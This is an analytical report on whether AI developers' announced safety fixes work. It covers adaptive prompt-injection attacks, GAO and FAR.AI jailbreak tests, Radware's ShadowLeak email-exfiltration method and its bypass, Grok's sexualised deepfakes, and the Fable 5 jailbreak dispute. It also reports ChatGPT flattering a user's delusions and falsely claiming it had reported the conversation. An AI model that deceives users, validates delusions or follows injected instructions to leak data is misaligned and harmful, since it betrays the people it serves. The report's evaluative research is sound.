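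The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is sometimes smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Fixed tests overstated the strength of the defences on both models, by amounts a reader could not have predicted.

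Researchers had already learned this lesson with image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by making small changes to a picture. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures in 2017, and reviews in 2018 and 2020 broke many more published defences. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who worked on those reviews, also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues write that defences published at top conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks. One approach did give meaningful protection, at least against the kinds of attack it covered. It generated fresh attacks against the model throughout training instead of using a list prepared beforehand. Nasr and colleagues consider current testing of language models worse than the testing of image classifiers was a decade ago, because designers often reuse old prompts or run generic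 attacks without adjusting them.

### Defences that have held up

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations by an automated attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets and changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but an ordinary software filter that checked each response before the user saw it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

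This result is impressive, but the task is fairly easy because the developer of such a filter knows exactly which secrets it must catch. A filter for dangerous knowledge is much less likely to be as successful, because nobody can write down every possible version of a recipe for poison gas.

Another promising approach is to have an agent settle its plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written, so that a planted instruction can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left out defences of this type, including one called CaMeL, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the researchers had helped to design CaMeL, so they had an interest in its reputation, but their technical reason is a good one. Such defences also limit the agent, which can't do jobs where the next step depends on what it reads.

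CaMeL and Progent, two similar defenses against prompt injection, may still be vulnerable to attackers who know the rules these systems enforce. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to test them against such attackers. According to the paper, whether they would survive a strong attack of this kind is an open question.

Partial successes are more common. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios involving false claims of authority, where 13 of 45 and 10 of 45 attacks had previously succeeded. In a scenario about protecting a password, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both before and after the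 change. If a developer announced that the paragraph reduces successful attacks by about a third, that average would not reflect the lack of improvement in the password scenario.

*MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious passages from a document and keeps the rest. The designers attacked it themselves with full knowledge of how it works, and they report that it was the only defence they compared that remained usable. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers attack their own defences, and few do, but this is still one attack by people who want the defence to succeed.

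Models themselves have also become harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make only 150 queries and 66% with the largest budget. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro, without added defences, had failed in all of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the 2025 results probably understate how well the best current models resist attacks. A third of attacks succeeding would still be alarming for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

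### Tests of products on the market

In April 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) obtained attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in secret tests. They randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing and two to an attack on the grid, and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that each platform took less than 12 hours.

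In every case, the investigators' prompts triggered a safeguard response, such as a refusal, the removal of information or the suspension of an account, and the investigators got around it with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information would be useful to an attacker. ABC News reports that the experts included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.

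Four successes in four tests are enough to refute a claim that nobody can get such plans from these products. They do not give a success rate for ordinary attempts, because the investigators kept going until they had a plan. They also cannot be used to rank the companies, because GAO did not disclose which platform produced which result. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. It is concerned that the platforms assembled the information within hours when the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months, though four tests can give only a rough idea of the time saved.

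All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. They may well have, but the spring results cannot show whether the improvements work. GAO could find out by repeating the tests, ideally with investigators who know what changed and try to get around it.

FAR.AI tested a product whose developer seems to have left a known weakness in place. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests for help with terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three kinds of attack, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model remained almost as capable as before.

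One of the three was a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on the new model every time without any changes. Struppek and colleagues do not cite any statement by DeepSeek that it had fixed this jailbreak, so the result does not show that a fix claim was false. Still, users cannot assume that a developer has dealt with a public jailbreak just because it has released a new model. Testing the model against a fixed list of attacks would have exposed the problem if the list had included this jailbreak. Such a test gives strong evidence of danger when a model fails, but only weak evidence of safety when it passes.

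### Broken safeguards can still slow attackers down

A safeguard that eventually fails may still be worth having if it makes attacks slower, more expensive or easier to notice. In the AgentDojo tests, the median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. That comparison leaves out the scenarios where the attack never succeeded, so it understates the difference. An extra 33 queries make little difference to an attacker who can send them automatically, but much more to one who has to plant each attempt in a real email and may never learn what the agent did with it.

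In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. Participants eventually beat MELON, but a typical attempt became far less likely to work. MELON did not help on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, where the success rate was 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it. With some other defences, attackers did better against the defended model than the undefended one, probably because the participants in each challenge differed in skill. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers, as long as nobody relies on them alone.

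Struppek and colleagues estimate that their three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's effort. The 15-minute attack was the public jailbreak. Because the same text works for many different requests, an attacker would have to spend that time only once.

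## What happened after companies announced fixes to their chatbots?

An announced fix is easiest to judge when outsiders test the same product soon afterwards, as happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 January 2026, Musk's social media platform, X, announced that it had stopped Grok from undressing real people in photographs, and reporters began testing it the same day. OpenAI's October 2025 claim that it had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT is much harder to check, because the harm can build up over weeks of private conversation.

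### Grok's sexualised images

People can use Grok through its X account, which replies to posts publicly, a private chat window inside X, or xAI's separate app and website. In late December 2025, xAI added a button for editing any image posted on X. Users were soon asking Grok to put real women and children in bikinis and sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

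X's safety team announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to prevent "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. The wording literally covers only the public account, but few readers would have noticed. The German broadcaster DW described the measures as restrictions on "its AI chatbot Grok".

The most detailed list of what changed is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. Users had got past the old filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". xAI told the investigators that on 8 January it had blocked Grok's public account from answering prompts that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and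 had limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. It said it had applied the same blocks to the chat window, the app and the website on 14 January. If so, all of Grok should have refused such requests from that day on.

Nine journalists tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. They uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, using invented stories in which the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of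 43 prompts (67%).

xAI may have improved something between the two rounds, but it did not answer when Reuters asked. With so few prompts, a gap of this size would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Both rates are far too high for a block that works. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so their figures do not show how Grok would have handled the worst requests. They also put the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time. xAI therefore can't blame the failures on the limits of current technology.

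A journalist at The Verge tested Grok on photos of himself. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), it removed his clothes for free in the app, in the chat window on X and on the website, where he did not need an account. Engadget wondered whether xAI's fix covered only women, but it did not reliably protect women either. The Reuters reporters got a picture of a woman in a purple bikini after telling Grok that they had not asked her permission.

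Other checks in the same fortnight are harder to interpret. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, by Desmarais, reports that the European non-profit AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This shows that Grok was still producing explicit images, but not how many requests it refused or how many of the images showed real people. Euronews tried its own prompt the next day, and Grok refused it with a reply that users could no longer reliably get such images. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is no evidence that they work, and one refusal is compatible with the Reuters results.

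In AI Forensics' (2026) samples of images from Grok's public account, the share showing people in minimal attire fell from around half between 25 December and 1 January to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. X made its announcement on the 14th, so most of the fall probably came from the changes of the previous week. Part of it may also reflect who could still use the tool, because verified users made 22% of the images before X began charging and virtually all of them afterwards. However, AI Forensics also found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that Grok could still produce far more explicit material, including full nudity, on the website and in the app.

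X's literal claim about "the Grok account" was therefore much more accurate than the claim most readers would have understood. Even the literal claim was not quite true, because the Canadian investigators found that people could still generate and share these images on X.

### What X and xAI replied

When journalists asked about these results, xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies". In March 2026, X told the Canadian investigators that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that it was unclear what total X had halved. If the starting figure was in the millions, a great many images remained. xAI provided no measure of success for the app and website. When the Office asked how many harmful images of adults and of children they had produced, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to work that out.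 It therefore could not know whether its fix had worked on the products where outsiders were reporting the worst failures.

X was more confident in an internal privacy assessment that it updated the same month. It wrote that the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its incident response procedure. The Office disagreed, pointing out that X had started the procedure on 28 December but the technical blocks came more than ten days later.

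The companies later told the Office that they had also improved the detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of children, stopped non-paying users from making images in one part of the app, and begun to search social media for images that had got through. In June the Office welcomed these safeguards but ruled that the companies had not shown that they worked, and it recorded the complaint as unresolved. The companies had declined its recommendation to suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient, but they agreed to submit quarterly reports with statistics, and independent audits, until the problem is "fully resolved", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). If the companies keep that promise, the audits will be much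 better evidence than anything they have published so far.

The following day, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that investigators had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. Those images might have been old, but Social Media Today, citing Wired, reported that Grok was still generating deepfake nudes from users' prompts months after the restrictions.

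In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its changes were "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because users could still make the images through the separate app and website. No court has found this, although the reporters' tests support the part about the app and website. X replied that it had "acted promptly to tighten" Grok's protections and that they were "designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people. Dupré (2026) quotes this reply in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* and writes that X took weeks to get the situation under control. "Designed to refuse" describes what X intends the protections to do, so it could be true however often they fail.

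Almost a year after the first images appeared, there is still no official finding on whether the safeguards work. In October, the investigation by Ofcom, the UK regulator, was still open and had not reached a provisional decision. Its findings may not cover the app and website, because Ofcom (2026) said in February that British law did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service.

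### ChatGPT and users in crisis

OpenAI's first big fix in this area was to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. This did not fix ChatGPT's wider tendency to agree with people who were losing touch with reality. In May, Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. According to Fortune (2025), he stopped believing this with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

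Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the entire conversation, about a million words long. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no ability to do. The conversation shows that the restored version could still feed a delusion for weeks, though a single case can't establish how common such episodes were after the rollback.

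The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died, according to *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* in The Decoder. These cases do not establish that ChatGPT caused each crisis or death.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and published *Helping people when they need it most*, which said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly give a suicidal user a helpline number at first, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The admission was useful because outsiders then knew to test long conversations, since a test made of single questions would miss this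 fault.

GPT-5 was less inclined to validate users' beliefs, but many users missed the warmth of GPT-4o. According to Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back and made GPT-5 more flattering. This kind of problem is harder to keep fixed because some users enjoy the behavior.

In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, and that it would therefore relax ChatGPT's restrictions. A coming version would behave more like "what people liked about 4o", and verified adults would be able to get erotica from December. Keegan, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*, notes that OpenAI had announced a 120-day plan for new protections only about a month earlier. Keegan's headline changed Altman's "mitigate" to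 "fixed", but this was not a wild misreading, because Altman was treating the problem as sufficiently solved to justify loosening the safeguards.

Altman gave no figures, but OpenAI published some about two weeks later in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. This figure measures how many users seem to be in trouble. It does not measure whether ChatGPT helped them or made them worse, and it would not necessarily fall if ChatGPT's answers improved.

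OpenAI also reported on the chatbot's answers. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, its automated graders judged that 92% of the updated GPT-5's responses met the company's standard, against 27% for the earlier GPT-5. It also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. This large improvement is the best evidence for Altman's claim, but OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the standard and ran the grading. The 27% score also casts doubt on whether the earlier model, from August, was safe.

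Adler responded in the New York Times that OpenAI should "show its work" if it had good reason to think it was ready for erotica. Tangermann reports that Adler called the new figures a "great first step" but criticised OpenAI for publishing them without the rates from earlier months. He was right about the share of users in distress, because a single month's figure cannot show a trend. The criticism does not apply to the graded answers, because OpenAI compared the new version with an older one.

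Some mental health professionals also thought that OpenAI was understating the risk. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the New York Times as reporting that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to constant validation. This suggests that more people could be harmed than the weekly figure of 0.07% implies, although the two estimates are not directly comparable because most people prone to delusional thinking will not be in crisis in any given week.

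Some outside evidence supports OpenAI. The New York Times reported that an M.I.T. laboratory, which had worked with the company on an earlier study, found the newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Simulated crises are easier to repeat than real ones, but they may leave out whatever kept Brooks talking for three weeks.

Four months after Altman's statement, OpenAI wrote that it was working on new methods for simulating extended mental health conversations and promised to share more within weeks, but it reported no results at the time. It also wrote that a California court had coordinated several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, with more to come. The families' complaints are allegations, and OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts came out in court. The trials could reveal internal test results from before and after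 the fix, which would be far more informative than either side's public statements.

OpenAI had probably reduced the problem considerably by October, so it would be unfair to call Altman's claim false. But when he made it, OpenAI had published nothing that would let an outsider confirm the improvement, and he used the claim to justify making ChatGPT more like the model that had caused so much trouble.

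### Three more repairs

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. About eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a code update that was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

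xAI kept at least one of its promises, because it did publish the prompts. A review that catches unauthorised changes may also have worked as described, since xAI did not call the July change unauthorised. Its May repairs were aimed at one way in which Grok could go wrong, and the July failure arrived by another. The monitoring team is harder to defend, given that it was supposed to catch whatever the other checks missed.

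OpenAI's first fix for a data leak in ChatGPT similarly stopped the original attack but not a slightly different one. In 2025 the security firm Radware demonstrated an attack it called ShadowLeak, in which a prompt injection in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent collect private details from a user's inbox, attach them to a web address and open it, which sent the details to the site's owner. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses in this way. Radware then gave ChatGPT a ready-made list of addresses, one for each letter and digit, and told it to open them in the order that spelled out the stolen data. This got around the fix because ChatGPT never had to alter an address. OpenAI blocked the second attack in December 2025, before Radware published it.

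The oldest of these cases predates chatbots. In 2015, Google Photos, which sorts people's pictures by subject, labelled photos of two Black people as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. In 2018, Wired tested the app on tens of thousands of animal pictures and found that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing, although the app could find many other animals. The New York Times found much the same in 2023. Google had made sure that the app would not repeat the insult, but eight years later the company evidently still did not trust it to tell people from gorillas.

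### Fixes that seem to have held

Google's crude fix lasted. The app stopped producing the offensive label, and users could no longer search for gorillas, which was a small loss to most of them. The withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update also lasted. Both fixes held because a company that removes a label or an entire update does not have to predict every prompt that might trigger the fault.

Regulators have also accepted at least one repair by X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes how the UK regulator found that, under certain conditions, accounts with no proof of age could still see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. Ofcom told X, which immediately made changes so that the check applied consistently. Ofcom was satisfied enough to set that part of its investigation aside, though it made no formal finding and has not described how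 it tested the change. The repair is still more credible because a regulator with legal powers to demand information had at least looked at the evidence, and because an age check is ordinary software.

The improvements to Grok's public account and to GPT-5 also count as successes, with the reservations already given. Other successes are hard to document because security researchers often report a flaw, hear that the company has dealt with it and move on. If nobody later publishes a way around the fix, it may have worked, or nobody may have tried very hard to break it.

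### Why there is no overall failure rate

These cases are almost useless for estimating how often announced fixes fail, since they became known largely because the fixes failed. The Reuters investigation prompted OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. If Grok had refused all 98 of the reporters' prompts, there would have been no incident to record and probably no article.

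Nobody keeps a list of the fixes that companies have announced, so we can't calculate what share of them failed. Suppose developers announced 200 fixes in a year, and journalists and researchers showed that 10 of them didn't work. If all the others worked, the failure rate was 5%. But if outsiders tested only 12 of the 200, then 10 of those 12 failed, and that share may not apply to the rest because the testers probably picked the fixes that looked weakest. The true rate could be almost anything from 5% upwards.

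People would also have to agree on what counts as failure. Grok complied with 82% of the reporters' prompts, which is a failure by any sensible standard. A drop from half of all sampled images to under a tenth, or a halving of violations, is harder to classify. Even clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when OpenAI asked them whether ChatGPT's responses to people in distress were acceptable. The standard also depends on what the company announced. A claim to have reduced a problem is true if the rate falls at all, but a claim to have stopped it is false if a single case gets through. A tally that ignored this difference would rank a company that solved most of a problem but overstated its success below one that achieved little and promised less.

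A public register of fix claims could solve much of this if someone entered each claim on the day the company made it, before anyone knew the outcome. Each entry would need to quote the claim exactly and say where it appeared. It would also need to name the product, its version and each way of reaching it, because a single entry for "Grok" would not have distinguished the public account from the website. The entry would then need to describe what the company changed, the failure rate before the change, and any test results, including the number of attempts and the name of the tester.

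The register's testers would then have to set a threshold for failure in advance and schedule tests at fixed intervals, for instance after a week, after three months and after each new model. They would have to publish passes as well as failures, and list the claims they hadn't managed to test. For private harms like the one Brooks suffered, they would need data that only the company holds. The register should also note whether the company corrected its announcement when the evidence changed. With a few hundred such entries, researchers could work out how often fixes fail and whether some kinds last longer than others.

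## What was claimed and shown when Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak?

In June 2026 the US government heard of a jailbreak in Fable 5 and imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after Anthropic had built a fix. Few claims of a fix have mattered so much to a developer, but outsiders could check very little of this one.

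Anthropic released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners because it was good at hacking. It considered Fable 5 fit for the public mainly because safety classifiers caught requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in its launch post of 9 June that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing.

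Someone could still have got past the safeguards, because Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user deal with the model as if it had no safeguards. A technique that unlocked a single hacking task would not count. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. The 1,000 hours are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say in the post how many people took part or how skilled they were.

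The figure also changed as others repeated it. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* gave 1,000 hours as the combined total for internal and external testers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the total for all testers at "thousands of hours".

### The first jailbreak claims

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. It also argued that bypassing a model's own refusals does not disable the separate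 classifiers, which guard against the worst risks.

Anthropic may well have been right that the answers were harmless, but it based that conclusion on its own records, and readers had only the screenshots. Its argument that this was not a real jailbreak is weaker. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. But three weeks later, Anthropic defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it listed training the model to decline requests among those safeguards. It also included a category of "minor" jailbreaks that do little harm. By that definition, Pliny's technique was a jailbreak if it got Fable 5 to answer questions it had been trained to refuse.

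The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 in the same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards to information that could help in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*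 (2026), the NSA replied that it was possible to remove Fable 5's guardrails.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

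At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

The jailbreak was probably not the government's only concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic over which foreign organisations it had allowed to use Mythos. Sacks denied that earlier disputes with the company had played any part. If they did, the government's decision to lift the controls is weaker evidence that the fix worked, because the two sides may also have settled other matters.

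### Was it a jailbreak?

Amazon has not published its report. The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. The model refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied with a reworded one. After several more manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing whether the repairs worked.

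Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass". People who maintain software need to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and she thought that trying to block the behaviour would only make the model worse at helping them. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. The company did choose her to read the report. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence of what comparable models can do than of what Amazon found.

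Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done when jailbroken. On 12 June it said that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June it added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic did not publish these tests, but Moussouris agreed that other leading models would find the same flaws.

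This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained added little to what an attacker could already do. It does not show what the same technique would have achieved on code with undiscovered flaws, where Anthropic says Mythos 5 outperforms every other model. If Amazon's researchers used only known and planted flaws, as Moussouris describes, their report does not show this either. A government official would have good reason to ask for a test before assuming the technique was harmless.

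The officials' objection to the safeguard also had some merit. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. It listed developing exploits as high-risk and wrote that it blocks their automatic generation. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems to fall into the high-risk group, even if a defender might use the same code to test a repair. Anthropic nevertheless described the Amazon case as routine defensive work within the "safety margin", its term for probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

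Amazon did find a jailbreak by the ordinary definition, since Fable 5 gave the researchers something its safeguards were supposed to withhold. Moussouris is right that this is very different from handing a stranger a cyberweapon. Sacks argued that a bypass enabling the use of a cyberweapon would almost have to be serious, but nobody has published evidence that this one enabled that. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, but he still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

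The government also seems to have asked for something no developer could deliver. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official complained to Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the issues seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch. Yet Anthropic had said at launch that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A person close to the company also said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald.

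### What Anthropic said about the fix

In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic explained the fix in its redeployment post.

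Anthropic first claimed that it had trained an improved classifier that "targets and blocks the behavior described in the report". It was usefully specific about what had changed, and did not claim to have altered the model itself. Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic was right about that, the fix changed which model handled these requests but did little to reduce the help available to an attacker. In that case, the fix is best understood as a response to the government's demand, because Anthropic did not think the behaviour was dangerous.

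Anthropic next claimed that the classifier blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases. It did not say what it counted as a case, how many it ran or who ran them, and blocking 99% of 100 attempts would be much weaker evidence than blocking 99% of 100,000. It also gave no figure for the old classifier. The replay experiments showed that an attack can fail on a second try even if nothing has been fixed, so readers cannot tell how much the fix improved the block rate. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test without Amazon's report.

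Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model "may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker". It did not publish or summarise any of these answers, so readers have to trust its judgement that they were harmless. A security expert could have reviewed a sample privately, as Moussouris did with the Amazon report, and published a verdict without revealing the technique.

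Anthropic also wrote that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If this describes CAISI's view accurately, it is valuable evidence from people with expertise and unusual access. But CAISI apparently also thought highly of the old safeguards, which Amazon had got past, so its praise cannot show that the new classifier was any better.

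CAISI's own account would help, but it does not seem to have published one. In December 2026, the publications list of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, included assessments of several Chinese models but nothing about Fable 5. This does not mean that CAISI disagreed with Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports before the dispute began. On the day the controls ended, Republican senator Ted Budd urged the White House to let it resume, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CAISI was publishing again by July, when it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with its British counterpart.

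The government's public statements did not provide the missing test results. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, based the withdrawal of export restrictions on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means goods reaching people who should not have them. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick said that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including that it would proactively detect and address security risks, so the government accepted promises about future conduct as well as a repair.

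Anthropic's broadest claim was that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 "at the time of writing". This wording is good because it leaves room for a later discovery. But the public had been able to use the model for less than four days when Anthropic made the claim, so most of the evidence must have come from testers with special access. Anthropic did not say in the post whether the UK institute had got any further with the universal jailbreak it had begun to develop before the launch.

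Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but did not say how much more often. It could probably have produced a figure. Before the fix, it had reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later reported that a revised biology classifier had cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. A similar figure for coding would have shown customers how much worse the product had become for them.

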